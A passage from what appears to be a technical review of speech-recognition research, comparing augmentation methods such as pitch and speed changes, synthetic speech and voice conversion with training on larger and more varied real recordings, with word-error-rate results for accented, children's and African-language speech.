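| Voice changes, 60,000 | 21.8% | 40.3% | 58.0% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI's Whisper Base | 13.0% | 22.0% | 31.7% | 50.9% |

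Liu and colleagues report a WER reduction of up to 19.24%, which is the fall in percentage points on MyST, from 77.3% to 58.0%. This compares 60,000 hours of training with augmentation to 20,000 hours without it, so it mixes the effect of augmentation with that of longer training. When both models had 20,000 hours, the reduction was 14.2 points. On accented speech, the reduction was 16.3 points with the longer training and 11.7 points with equal training. An unaugmented model might not have gained from longer training, as Ko and colleagues found on Mandarin, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

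SpecMix, which fills masked strips with pieces of other recordings, is a more informative comparison. After equal training, it had a slightly lower error rate on accented speech than the voice changes (44.1% against 44.9%), although it was not designed to imitate accents. Ordinary masking also came within about a point of the voice changes there. On children's speech, the voice changes did better than SpecMix by 4.4 points on MyST and 2.9 on ENNI. They did worse than SpecMix on LibriSpeech, so greater general accuracy cannot explain this advantage. Pitch shifting is a likely cause, because it imitates a difference between the training speakers and children, but Liu and colleagues did not test the three changes separately.

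Whisper Base has the same architecture but was trained on 680,000 hours of varied speech. It had about half the WER of the best augmented model on both L2-Arctic and MyST. Augmentation and longer training together closed 47% of the gap between the unaugmented model and Whisper on L2-Arctic, 42% on MyST and only 20% on ENNI.

### Why warps and speed changes do not create accents

*Generating foreign accent* (Henter, 2018) lists pronunciation errors, stress, intonation, pauses, the duration of sounds and the overall rate of speech among the cues that make speech sound foreign. Pronunciation errors are often the most important. A tempo change can imitate a different overall rate, but a uniform warp or speed change cannot replace one speech sound with another.

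A frequency warp cannot reproduce some of the vowel differences between accents. An average American man says "ship" with resonances near 390 and 1,990 hertz, and "sheep" with resonances near 270 and 2,290. Many Spanish speakers of English use a similar vowel for both words. Turning the vowel of "ship" into that of "sheep" requires lowering the first resonance by about 31% and raising the second by 15%. A warp multiplies both by the same factor, so they move in the same direction and the result is the same vowel from a larger or smaller speaker. For the same reason, developers of systems that identify people by voice use speed changes to create artificial speakers, as *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction* (2025) describes.

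Stress depends on contrasts within a word. Someone who stresses the second syllable of "comfortable" makes it longer, louder or higher than the others. A uniform change in speed, tempo or vocal tract length alters all the syllables equally, so the stress stays where it was. These changes are even less able to cover regional vocabulary. They leave the transcript the same, so they cannot add the Scottish word "outwith" to a collection that lacks it.

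Random changes to individual vowels, like those of Liu and colleagues, are more flexible but still don't reproduce the regular patterns of an accent. Riaz, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition*, note that speakers who share a first language depart from standard English in predictable ways. They trained a model to identify speech sounds in L2-Arctic, using pitch shifts, tempo changes, warping, noise and another small distortion. The error rate was 14.7% with or without these augmentations. Their best model had an error rate of 13.5%, which rose to 13.8% without warping, but a version with no augmentation and a simpler training method had an error rate of 13.6%. Differences this small may be due to chance.

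Uniform changes such as speed perturbation miss much of what a recognizer can learn from accented speech. In *Exploring Data Augmentation in Bias Mitigation Against Non-Native-Accented Speech*, Zhang, Herygers and colleagues (2023) tested a Dutch and Flemish recognizer on Flemish read aloud by non-native speakers. When they added 11 hours of native speech from the same collection as the test to the training data, WER was 25.4%. With 9 hours of non-native speech instead, it was 12.5%, and with both it was 11.0%. Adding speed-changed copies of the native speech then lowered it only to 10.0%, and copies of the non-native speech lowered it to 9.4%.

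Speed changes can still be useful when some accented recordings are available. In *Data Augmentation Improves Recognition of Foreign Accented Speech*, Fukuda, Fernandez and colleagues (2018) found that changing the speed helped more than adding noise or artificially changing the voice, and that their augmentations together reduced WER by up to 30% in relative terms. But they altered recordings of Latin American and Asian speakers of English, so the training speech already contained those accents, and the speed changes gave the recognizer more voices with them.

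## Synthetic speech as training data for recognizers

Computer-generated speech can add new words and accents to training data, which speed changes and frequency warps cannot. Text-to-speech turns written sentences into audio, so developers can use it to train a recognizer on new words and subjects. Voice conversion changes the speaker's voice or accent in a real recording but keeps the sentence, so it adds variety in speakers but no new words. Developers already have the transcript in both cases.

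### From written text to training speech

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Speech Recognition with Augmented Synthesized Speech*, used a synthesizer that can imitate many speakers. Their process has these steps:

1. Choose the text. Either reuse the training transcripts or generate new sentences with a language model trained on them, keeping short sentences that the model rates as reasonably likely.
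2. Choose a voice. The synthesizer represents each voice as a list of 256 numbers, which the program takes from a randomly chosen training recording.
3. Synthesize the sentence in that voice.
4. Have an existing recognizer transcribe the result, and discard it if the WER is above 20%. This removed 10% to 20% of the recordings, typically because the synthesizer had stopped too early or babbled at the end.
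5. Mix the remaining recordings with real speech.

The effect of synthetic speech depends on the voices used. Rosenberg and colleagues added a synthetic copy of LibriSpeech's 960 hours of audiobooks to the training data. WER on test-other, the harder test set, fell from 13.9% to 13.8% when the copy used voices from other training speakers. It rose to 14.8% when each sentence kept its original speaker's voice, and to 14.9% with randomly generated voices. A better-sounding synthesizer with only one voice raised it to 24.8%.

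Filtering can be unreliable because a recognizer trained on real speech may misjudge synthetic speech. *SpeeChain* (2023) reports that word error rate (WER) from such a recognizer was a poor measure of the quality of synthetic recordings, and that training on them helped despite some errors. A strict filter may also discard the unusual pronunciations that a developer wants to add.

Developers often add noise and echo to synthetic speech before mixing it with real recordings. In *SynthASR*, Fazel, Yang and colleagues (2021) gave each synthetic recording a 60% chance of room echo and a separate 60% chance of background noise. The proportion of synthetic speech also needs tuning, as *Training Neural Speech Recognition Systems with Synthetic Speech Augmentation* (2018) found in early experiments on LibriSpeech.

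### The gap between synthetic and real speech

A recognizer trained on synthetic speech can transcribe it almost perfectly and still fail on real speech. Liu and colleagues trained a model with the architecture of Whisper Base from scratch on sentences from written dialogues, all read by one voice of the synthesizer Kokoro. Its WER was close to 0% on synthetic speech and over 100% on real speech, where it mostly repeated single letters or words.

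They then used all 54 of Kokoro's voices and varied the speed, pitch and loudness. WER on LibriSpeech fell to between 70% and 80% at best, and further training pushed it back above 100%. WER on synthetic speech stayed near 0% throughout, so a developer who tested only on synthetic speech would have missed the high error rate on real speech.

Kokoro had not been trained on the test data, but Rosenberg and colleagues used a synthesizer that had learned from LibriSpeech itself. A recognizer trained only on that synthesizer's output did better than one trained on Kokoro's, with a WER of 32.4% on the cleaner test set, test-clean, and 66.1% on test-other. Training on real recordings of the same sentences gave WERs of 4.8% and 13.9%.

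Hu, Armandpour and colleagues (2021), in *SYNT++*, divide the gap into four parts:

- artifacts that real speech does not contain, such as structured noise or words that don't match the text
- kinds of speech that the synthesizer produces too often
- kinds that it produces too rarely
- kinds that it never produces, such as missing accents

To measure the whole gap between synthetic and real speech, researchers can train one recognizer on synthetic speech and another on real speech, test both on real speech, and divide the first recognizer's WER by the second's. *Evaluating Speech Synthesis by Training Recognizers on Synthetic Speech* (2023) explains that training on real speech and testing on synthetic speech is less informative, because a recognizer can score perfectly on synthetic examples that barely resemble real speech if different words are easy to tell apart.

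Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2022), in *Evaluating and reducing the distance between synthetic and real speech distributions*, compared training on synthetic speech with training on real speech, with 10 hours of speech. They gave the synthesizer the same speakers and sentences as the real recordings, yet the word error rate was 48.6% after training on synthetic speech and 13.3% after training on real speech, a ratio of 3.66. They also compared how pitch, loudness, speaking rate, noise, echo and voice characteristics varied in the two sets.

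Making the synthesizer vary these properties more realistically lowered the ratio to 3.55, and adding noise and simulated echo lowered it to 3.31. By then the differences in pitch, loudness and echo had almost disappeared, so most of the gap must come from something these measurements don't capture, such as finer variation in how people pronounce individual sounds.

One likely cause is that many synthesizers are trained to minimize the squared difference between their spectrogram and a real one. People can say a sentence in many ways, and the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of those readings, which is smoother than any real one. A diffusion model instead starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so it can produce a different reading each time.

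Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2024), in *Beyond Oversmoothing*, compared the two approaches. With 100 hours of speech from 62 speakers, the ratio was 3.9 for the squared-error synthesizer and 7.4 for the diffusion model. With 2,500 hours from 1,531 speakers, it was 2.6 and 1.46. They modeled the ratio for D hours of data as

ratio(D) = A · D^(−α) + B · D^(−γ)

The first term shrinks quickly and the second slowly. For the diffusion model, γ was 0.06, so once the first term is negligible, doubling the data reduces the ratio by only about 4%. They estimate that matching real speech would take at least a million hours. These tests used the same speakers throughout, so the ratio does not include the difficulty of unfamiliar speakers.

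The ratio also depends on the recognizer. Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2024) found in *On the Effect of Purely Synthetic Training Data* that three types of recognizer differed in their sensitivity to synthetic training speech.

### Choosing and separating synthetic examples

Hu and colleagues reduce the harm from imperfect synthetic speech in two ways. They first train a classifier to estimate the probability D that an example is real. Real examples of that kind are then r times as common as synthetic ones, where

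r = D / (1 − D)

The program keeps a synthetic example with probability r/M, where M is the largest r found so far. If M is 4, it keeps about 25% of examples with D = 0.5 and about 6% of those with D = 0.2. This filtering removes artifacts and corrects the proportions of different kinds of speech, but it cannot add an accent that the synthesizer never produces.

Hu and colleagues' other change is to batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values using their running average and spread. They keep separate averages for real and synthetic speech, and use only those from real speech after training.

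Their larger recognizer had a WER of 6.9% on test-other when trained on LibriSpeech's 960 real hours, and 7.4% when 960 synthetic hours of the same sentences were simply added. Selecting examples reduced this to 7.0%, separate averages to 6.7%, and both together to 6.5%. Most of the benefit came from the separate averages, which let the network treat real and synthetic speech differently.

Other proposals also limit the influence of synthetic speech. *On the Relevance of Phoneme Duration Variability of Synthesized Training Data* (2023) lists giving synthetic speech less weight in the part of the network that processes sound, and penalizing departures from what the network learned from real speech. Tran, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *R2S*, instead bring the representation of real speech closer to that of synthetic speech.

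### Adding synthetic speech to audiobooks

Synthetic speech is much more useful alongside real speech than on its own. *You Do Not Need More Data* (2020) describes a synthesizer and a recognizer trained on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech. The synthesizer then generated speech from the transcripts of another 360 hours. The table gives WER without a separate language model.

| Training speech | test-clean | test-other |
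|---|---|---|
| 100 real hours | 11.2% | 24.9% |
| + 360 synthetic hours | 6.8% | 19.9% |
| + 360 real hours, transcribed by the recognizer | 6.8% | 17.1% |
| + 360 real hours, correct transcripts | 5.1% | 14.1% |

Synthetic speech gave 72% of the improvement that correctly transcribed recordings gave on test-clean, but only 46% on test-other. The study suggests that the synthetic speech reinforced a North American accent, and that speakers in test-other are further from that accent. For these speakers, real recordings with imperfect machine transcripts helped more than synthetic speech with correct transcripts.

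The benefit of synthetic speech shrinks as the amount of real data grows. In *Generating Synthetic Audio Data for Attention-Based Speech Recognition Systems*, Rossenbach, Zeyer and colleagues (2019) used it to reduce WER by up to 33% in relative terms with 100 hours of real speech, but by at most 5% with 960 hours. These gains were mostly independent of those from masking.

Hu and colleagues report an even larger gain with 100 real hours, from 20.9% to 13.2% on test-other. However, their synthesizer was trained on 555 hours of LibriSpeech, so the recognizer benefited indirectly from real recordings beyond its own 100 hours. All of these tests used real speech from audiobooks, like the training data, so they provide little evidence about robustness to natural shift.

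### Learning a new subject from text

Rosenberg and colleagues also tested a different domain, a 76-hour collection of short sentences read in varied recording conditions. WER was 32.9% without augmentation. Adding synthetic copies of the training sentences gave 33.0% with a synthesizer trained on this collection and 34.2% with one trained on audiobooks. Adding 400,000 new synthetic sentences lowered WER to 30.7% with the first synthesizer and 32.0% with the second. Synthetic speech therefore helped only when it added new text as well as new voices, and it helped more when the synthesizer was trained on the target domain. Adding 960 hours of real audiobooks instead gave 30.9%.

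Fazel and colleagues used text-to-speech to teach Amazon's general-purpose recognizer the names of medicines, for which they had no training recordings. They combined 150 sentence templates with 600 names to make 5,000 hours of synthetic speech. After a stage with slightly more synthetic speech, they trained the recognizer on a mixture of 98% real and 2% synthetic speech. This reduced WER on medication requests by a relative 86% but raised it on ordinary requests by about 1%. Two further stages on real speech alone removed that increase but cut the reduction on medication requests to 65%.

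The test consisted of eight hours of real speech, so the recognizer identified words in human speech after learning them from synthetic voices. Fazel and colleagues do not report how many of the test's medicine names were among the 600 used in training.

Developers can also adapt a recognizer with new text without turning it into speech. *Can Unpaired Textual Data Replace Synthetic Speech in ASR Model Adaptation* reports that synthetic speech worked better, even when it came from an older, lower-quality type of synthesizer.

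### Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa

For many languages, even text is scarce. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) used language models to write hundreds of thousands of sentences in each of three languages, then synthesized speech from them. Recording people costs at least 100 to 150 dollars per hour, and they estimate that their method cost less than 1% as much.

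Native speakers need to check the generated text. When DeRenzi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa, it wrote good Hausa instead, yet three of the ten Kanuri reviewers rated it highest. The researchers filtered the audio from one synthesizer, XTTS, by transcribing it with a recognizer and comparing only the length of the transcript with that of the text. This catches invented or missing words without requiring an accurate recognizer, and it removed about 27% of the audio.

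The table gives WER for Hausa with synthetic speech from XTTS. The real training speech came from NaijaVoices, so the other two test sets measure performance under natural shift.

| Training speech | NaijaVoices | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real hours | 24.1% | 30.2% | 19.5% |
| 100 real + 400 synthetic | 24.6% | 28.6% | 18.0% |
| 250 real hours | 23.0% | 27.8% | 19.0% |
| 250 real + 250 synthetic | 22.9% | 26.2% | 18.7% |
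| 500 real hours | 22.5% | 26.9% | 17.9% |

DeRenzi and colleagues emphasize that training on 250 real and 250 synthetic hours roughly matched training on 500 real hours. But 250 real hours alone came within about a point of 500, so synthetic speech had little room to help. The results with 100 real hours are more informative. Adding synthetic speech lowered WER by about 1.6 points on both unfamiliar collections and raised it by 0.5 points on the familiar one.

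The synthesizer was trained on Bible readings, not on either test collection. However, half of the themes given to the language model came from topics common in FLEURS, which favors the synthetic data on that test. Native speakers found another synthesizer, YourTTS, clearer and more natural, but 400 hours of its speech gave little or no benefit on the unfamiliar collections and raised WER on NaijaVoices to 27.3%.

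All the Bible readers were men, yet the resulting Hausa recognizers did not do worse on women's voices. Training also included real speech, which may have prevented such a bias.

Results were less consistent in the other two languages, which had only 19 and 34 hours of real speech. For Dholuo, 19 synthetic hours reduced WER from 30.7% to 28.8% on Common Voice but did not help on FLEURS. For Chichewa, WER on the Zambezi Voice collection fell from 19.8% to 18.5% with 68 synthetic hours, but was 21.2% with 136 hours and 18.7% with 307 hours.

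### New words or new voices

Some synthesizers can now clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, which lets researchers vary the text and the voice separately. Goodarzi and colleagues did this with OmniVoice, a 2026 synthesizer. They cloned the voices of 80 children from each of two speech collections, ENNI (stories) and MyST (science conversations). They then fine-tuned the small Whisper model on the synthetic speech and tested it on real recordings of other children.

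| Further training | WER on ENNI | WER on MyST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| ENNI voices, ENNI text | 16.4% | 21.0% |
| MyST voices, ENNI text | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| ENNI voices, MyST text | 24.5% | 20.6% |
| MyST voices, MyST text | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| Real ENNI recordings | 8.8% | 21.7% |
| Real MyST recordings | 17.7% | 14.6% |

The text used to generate the synthetic speech affected WER more than the voices did. Speech generated from ENNI text reduced WER on ENNI with voices from either collection, while speech generated from MyST text raised it even with ENNI voices. Real MyST recordings reduced WER on ENNI to 17.7%, but synthetic MyST speech raised it to 26.5%. Synthetic speech from one subject area can therefore make a recognizer worse at another, even where real speech from the same area improves it.

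Liu and colleagues conclude that variety in voices matters more than variety in text. This can be reconciled with the Whisper result, because they trained from scratch, while Whisper had already been trained on many different real voices and had more to gain from relevant words.

The best synthetic set gave about 30% of the improvement that real ENNI recordings did. Adding it to the real recordings did not help on ENNI, where WER was 9.2% with both and 8.8% with real speech alone. On synthetic children's voices, the model trained on synthetic ENNI speech had a WER of 2.1%.

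Goodarzi and colleagues also report that cloning more children's voices helped on MyST, the unfamiliar collection, where WER fell from 22.6% with 5 voices to 20.8% with 40. This evidence is weaker because three runs with the same listed settings ranged from 21.0% to 22.1%.

The choice of synthesizer can also determine whether synthetic speech helps or harms. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025) studies dysarthric speech, which is slurred because the speaker has weak or poorly controlled muscles. With the synthesizer Parler-TTS, raising the proportion of synthetic speech from 10% to 50% lowered WER from 7.7% to 7.6%. With OpenVoice, raising it from 10% to 100% increased WER from 8.2% to 9.1%.

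### Converting one speaker into another

Voice conversion does not require a synthesizer for the target language, which makes it attractive where little speech exists. Baas and Kamper (2021), in *Voice Conversion Can Improve ASR in Very Low-Resource Settings*, trained a converter on English that works as follows:

1. Replace each 10-millisecond slice of the source recording with the nearest of 100 typical sounds, which removes much of the speaker's individual character.
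2. Compress a recording of another speaker into a single list of numbers that describes the voice.
3. Combine the two and generate speech with the original words in the new voice.

Steps 1 and 2 work against each other. Reducing speech to 100 sounds hides the original speaker but also makes the words less clear. A recognizer's word error rate on English recordings rose from 5.7% to 20.6% after conversion, so some converted recordings may no longer match their transcripts.

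Adding an equal amount of converted speech to 10 minutes of English training speech reduced a recognizer's WER on real LibriSpeech test speech from 47.7% to 43.8%. With one hour of training speech, it raised WER from 30.4% to 32.7%, and with 10 hours it made almost no difference. Baas and Kamper suspect that larger sets already have enough speaker variety, so the loss of clarity from conversion outweighs the benefit.

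They then used the converter on Afrikaans, Setswana, isiXhosa and Sepedi, none of which it had been trained on. Adding 10 minutes of converted speech to 10 minutes of real speech in each language reduced WER in all four, by 7 points in isiXhosa. Adding 50 minutes instead made results worse than no augmentation. The test speakers were new, but their recordings came from the same collections as the training speech. The experiment therefore shows a benefit for unfamiliar voices, and only when training data are extremely scarce.

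### Converting an accent

Accent conversion aims to change a speaker's pronunciation while keeping their voice. In *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues (2023) trained a converter to rebuild recordings from two inputs. The first holds the speaker's voice, rhythm and intonation, and the second the written characters and an accent label. They converted American speech by changing the label. The rhythm and intonation stayed American, so the method can imitate only part of an accent.

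One study added synthetic speech in seven accents to LibriSpeech and tested two recognizers on real speech. One recognizer was trained from scratch, and the other, HuBERT, had been pretrained on untranscribed American audiobooks. The table gives the word error rate (WER) before and after adding the synthetic speech.

| Test speech | Trained from scratch | Pretrained (HuBERT) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-other | 10.2% → 9.7% | 16.9% → 16.1% |
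| Arabic accent | 24.7% → 23.4% | 26.9% → 29.4% |
| Hindi accent | 23.5% → 22.4% | 26.9% → 28.0% |
| Mandarin accent | 33.9% → 32.2% | 34.2% → 37.3% |
| European accents, not synthesized | 37.9% → 37.6% | 43.4% → 43.1% |

For the recognizer trained from scratch, WER fell by about 5% relative on each of the three synthesized accents, but also by the same proportion on LibriSpeech, so much of the improvement may come from general regularization. Training with one accent at a time gives better evidence of an accent-specific effect. Synthetic Hindi-accented speech reduced WER on that accent from 23.5% to 22.0% and left WER on the Arabic and Mandarin accents almost unchanged.

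Neither recognizer improved much on European accents, which the converter had not learned. The converter had learned the other accents from L2-Arctic, the collection that also supplied the Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin test speech. L2-Arctic has only four speakers for each accent, so even the small gains may partly reflect those speakers' individual habits.

Do and Imai (2024), in *Improving Accented Speech Recognition using Data Augmentation based on Unsupervised Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, trained synthesizers on accented read speech without human transcripts. They generated new accented sentences to train recognizers, which they tested on real conversations from a different collection. WER was up to 6.1% lower, in relative terms, than for a recognizer trained further on LibriSpeech alone. Real accented speech can help far more when it closely matches the intended use, as it did in the Flemish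 experiments of Zhang, Herygers and colleagues.

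## Augmentation compared with larger and more varied speech data

Most of the augmentation experiments described so far started from a single collection of speech. Developers can also add real recordings from other sources, which bring in new rooms, microphones, speakers and topics at once. Augmentation then helps less, and several studies make it possible to estimate how much benefit remains.

### Five collections, then noise and echo

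Likhomanenko and colleagues compared augmentation with larger and more varied data, using one network design with 270 million parameters. They trained it separately on five public English collections: newspaper text read aloud (82 hours), TED talks (452), Common Voice (693), LibriSpeech (960) and telephone conversations (2,300). They then trained it on all five together, about 4,500 hours, and trained this joint model further with noise added to 40% of utterances and room echo to 20%. Every version used spectrogram masking, so the experiment measures what noise and echo add to masking and varied data.

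The table gives word error rate (WER) without a separate language model. None of these models was trained on CHiME-6, which contains conversations in people's homes, or on Facebook's private collection of social media videos. The last column gives the average WER across the test sets of the five public collections.

| Training speech | CHiME-6 | Videos, clean | Videos, noisy | Videos, extreme | Public tests |
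|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 70.5% | 24.1% | 32.0% | 44.1% | 20.0% |
| LibriSpeech | 79.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% | 50.3% | 17.4% |
| Telephone | 67.0% | 28.8% | 33.8% | 44.7% | 20.6% |
| All five | 56.9% | 16.0% | 22.4% | 32.9% | 6.6% |
| All five, with noise and echo | 51.7% | 15.6% | 21.5% | 32.7% | 6.8% |

On CHiME-6, combining the collections reduced WER by 10 points compared with the best single collection, and augmentation reduced it by another 5 points. The microphones in CHiME-6 are far from the speakers, so noise and echo are a large part of the shift. The final WER of 51.7% is close to the official baseline's 51.3%, and that baseline was trained on CHiME-6 and used a language model. But the best single model in the CHiME-6 challenge reached 38.6%.

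On the videos, varied data reduced WER by 8 to 11 points, while augmentation reduced it by less than 1 point. The videos also differ from the training data in accents and topics, which adding noise and echo doesn't reproduce. On the public tests, which are in-distribution for the joint model, augmentation raised average WER slightly. The increase was largest on telephone calls, where WER on CallHome rose from 9.7% to 10.3%.

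The joint training set was both larger and more varied, and the experiment does not separate the effects of size and variety. But the model trained on 452 hours of TED talks did better on all three sets of videos than the model trained on 2,300 hours of telephone speech. At this scale, how closely the training data resembles the target evidently matters more than the number of hours.

Likhomanenko and colleagues also fine-tuned both joint models on small amounts of video. On the noisy videos, the augmented model's WER was 0.9 points lower than the ordinary model's before fine-tuning, 0.8 points lower after 10 minutes of video and 0.4 points lower after an hour. After 10 hours the two were about equal, at 17.8% for the ordinary model and 17.9% for the augmented one. Both were then better than a model trained from scratch on 5,000 hours of video, which had a WER of 19.1%. Augmentation with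 noise and echo therefore helped most when little or no speech from the target was available.

### Whisper and 680,000 hours of web audio

For Whisper, Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. They removed transcripts that looked machine-generated and inspected the sources on which an early model made many errors. At first they used no augmentation and relied on the variety of the data for robustness. They did not expect much overfitting because training passed over the data only two or three times.

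Whisper Large V2 matched the LibriSpeech-trained recognizer on clean audiobooks, but its advantage on other test sets varied widely. Whisper's WER was 9.0% on Common Voice and 25.5% on CHiME-6, compared with 29.9% and 65.8% for the other model. On LibriSpeech's harder test set, the two were much closer, at 5.2% for Whisper and 6.2% for the other model.

Model size cannot explain all of this. The smallest Whisper model has 39 million parameters and a WER of 6.7% on clean LibriSpeech, yet it roughly matches the best LibriSpeech-trained model on other datasets. Whisper also did not need simulated noise in training to cope with noise. When Radford and colleagues mixed in the sound of a busy pub, many of the other recognizers outperformed Whisper at low noise levels, but all did worse than Whisper at signal-to-noise ratios below 10 decibels. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, varied data also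 improved recognition of accented and children's speech more than simulated voices did.

Radford and colleagues measured the effect of data quantity by training a medium-sized model on random fractions of the data. The hours in the table cover all languages and tasks.

| Training data | WER, English (12 test sets) | WER, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 hours | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 hours | 14.4% | 56.6% |
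| 54,486 hours | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 hours | 9.9% | 29.2% |

English improved quickly at first, but the last 12.5-fold increase in data lowered its WER by only 1 point. The same increase lowered WER by 7 points in other languages, which each had far less data. Across languages, WER halved for roughly every 16-fold increase in a language's training data.

Large V2 trained for 2.5 times as many passes as the original large model, with masking and other regularization. Together, these changes made almost no difference on average in English, where WER across the thirteen test sets other than clean LibriSpeech was 12.8%, compared with 12.9% for the original. Large V2 did better on interviews with African American speakers (16.2% against 19.4%) and worse on CallHome (17.6% against 15.8%). It improved more in some languages with less data. On Common Voice, WER fell from 23.5% to 19.7% in Hungarian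 and from 41.4% to 35.1% in Estonian. Longer training may account for much of these gains.

### Model size and groups of speakers

Shah and colleagues tested many recognizers on the same benchmark, Speech Robust Bench. It includes real meetings, dinner parties and accented speech, along with clean recordings altered by noise, echo, filters, changes of speed and pitch, sound effects and deliberate attacks. To score a model on natural or simulated conditions, they divide the rise in WER relative to clean speech by an estimate of how much the condition degrades sound quality. A lower score is better, and errors on mildly degraded speech count more.

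Whisper Large V2 had the best average score in English, at 13.0. Canary, an Nvidia model that led a public leaderboard at the time, came fifth with 17.5, although it was more accurate on clean speech. The difference was especially large for room acoustics, where Canary scored 15.3 and Whisper Large V2 scored 4.5. Whisper Medium, which was trained without any augmentation, scored 5.2. Shah and colleagues infer that the web audio used to train Whisper included speech from many acoustic environments. If so, training on sufficiently varied real recordings can largely replace augmentation with simulated room acoustics.

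Larger models were more robust within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, though not within HuBERT. Whisper Base scored 33.6 and Whisper Medium scored 15.4, although both had the same training data. Across all the models, hours of training data were only weakly related to robustness. Radford and colleagues varied the amount of data while keeping the model and the source of the data the same, whereas the models in Speech Robust Bench differ in both, so the two results do not conflict. Some wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models were pretrained on 60,000 hours of speech and still did badly on accents and meetings, so more hours do not guarantee the right kind of variety.

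Robustness also differed between groups of speakers. Whisper was less robust in Spanish than in English under almost every condition. Canary's WER rose by 205 percentage points on accented Spanish, far more than on accented English. On average, the models made more errors for women on English and Spanish audiobooks, but more for men on TED talks, Common Voice and meetings. This reversal suggests that the speakers and recordings in each collection affect the comparison, so a single collection cannot establish whether a recognizer is more accurate for one sex.

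### More speakers or more accents

In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) separately varied the number of speakers, the amount of speech and the diversity of accents in the training data. They fine-tuned a multilingual pretrained model on speech with one main accent, such as American English, and tested it on accents absent from that speech. The table gives the character error rate for a fixed amount of training speech (5 hours for English and Spanish, 2.5 hours for Mandarin).

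| Speakers | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3% | 7.8% | 60.3% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 7.5% | 51.6% |
| 15 | 15.7% | 7.2% | 39.9% |

More speakers helped in all three languages, even though each spoke for less time. With a single American speaker, adding recordings, up to 40 hours in total, kept improving results on American speech, but the error rate on non-native accents stayed at about 20%.

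Adding accents helped surprisingly little. When Yong and colleagues replaced up to four of 20 American speakers with Irish, British, Canadian or New Zealand ones, errors on non-native accents fell slightly and then rose again as more speakers were replaced. This was a weak test of accent variety, because each new accent had only one speaker and all were native accents.

The finding about speakers may explain why speed changes and voice conversion help when data are scarce, since both create artificial speakers. However, Yong and colleagues did not test artificial speakers.

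### Where current recognizers still fail

Training on large amounts of data has not made recognizers reliable for all accents. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 recognizers on English spoken in more than 100 African accents. The table compares WER on LibriSpeech with that on four of its collections.

| Recognizer | LibriSpeech | Read sentences | Parliaments | Medical conversations | Names, numbers and commands |
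|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large V3 | 2.0% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 31.8% | 43.2% |
| Parakeet 0.6B V2 | 1.7% | 30.2% | 18.5% | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | not reported | 24.7% | 64.4% | 30.8% | 52.5% |
| Sahara V2 | not reported | 11.8% | 13.0% | 18.1% | 11.7% |

Accent is only one cause of these errors. Many of the read sentences contain clinical terms, the parliamentary recordings are noisy, and the African names may be missing from a recognizer's training data. Recording length probably matters too. Canary-Qwen, another Nvidia model, had a WER of 18.2% on short parliamentary clips but over 96% on two sets of long conversations.

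Sahara V2 was trained on varied African English and did much better than the others on these four collections, which suggests that relevant recordings are still worth collecting. Its developer, Intron, employs the researchers and produced several of the test collections, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Tay and colleagues found a milder problem with accented English in their benchmark, WildASR. The seven recognizers they tested had WERs between 2.2% and 6.8% on non-native accents. Those recordings come from a cleaned-up version of Common Voice, a public collection that developers can train on. On regional accents of Mandarin, the recognizer Qwen2-Audio had a character error rate of 7.5%, while the other six ranged from 37.9% to 62.5%. But robustness in one language did not carry over to another. On Japanese recordings cut off mid-sentence, Qwen2-Audio's error rate was 224.4%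 because it produced long stretches of text that nobody had said.

Ordinary conversation also remains difficult. Compressing Korean speech with GSM, an older mobile phone codec, raised the average error rate by 2 points on read sentences and by 28 points on conversations. On English utterances of fewer than six words, such as "stop" or "how are you", WER ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%. Short clips contain little sound for a recognizer to work from, and Tay and colleagues point out that many developers remove them from training data or give them less weight. Adding noise to longer sentences would not make up for the shortage of short clips.

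### Augmentation while fine-tuning Whisper

When a large recognizer does badly in a language, developers often fine-tune it on recordings in that language. In *ASR Under Noise*, Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) did this for Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with tens of millions of speakers each. They used about 60 hours of read speech per language and compared fine-tuning on unaltered recordings, with masking, and with added background noise from 24 categories of sound. For testing, they mixed other speakers' recordings with noise from eight other categories. The table gives WER for Whisper Large V3.

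| Fine-tuning | Javanese, clean | Javanese, mild noise | Javanese, heavy noise | Sundanese, clean | Sundanese, mild noise | Sundanese, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 82.7% | 148.1% | 78.9% | 83.6% | 171.8% |
| Unaltered speech | 21.1% | 28.5% | 100.8% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 79.9% |
| With masking | 21.5% | 27.5% | 88.5% | 4.0% | 6.2% | 67.6% |
| With noise | 22.5% | 27.1% | 115.0% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 41.4% |

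Fine-tuning on real recordings lowered WER far more than adding noise or masking during training did. In mild noise, adding noise during training reduced WER by another 1.4 points in Javanese and 0.7 in Sundanese, and masking helped slightly less. On clean speech, adding noise during training raised WER in both languages for all four Whisper models in the study.

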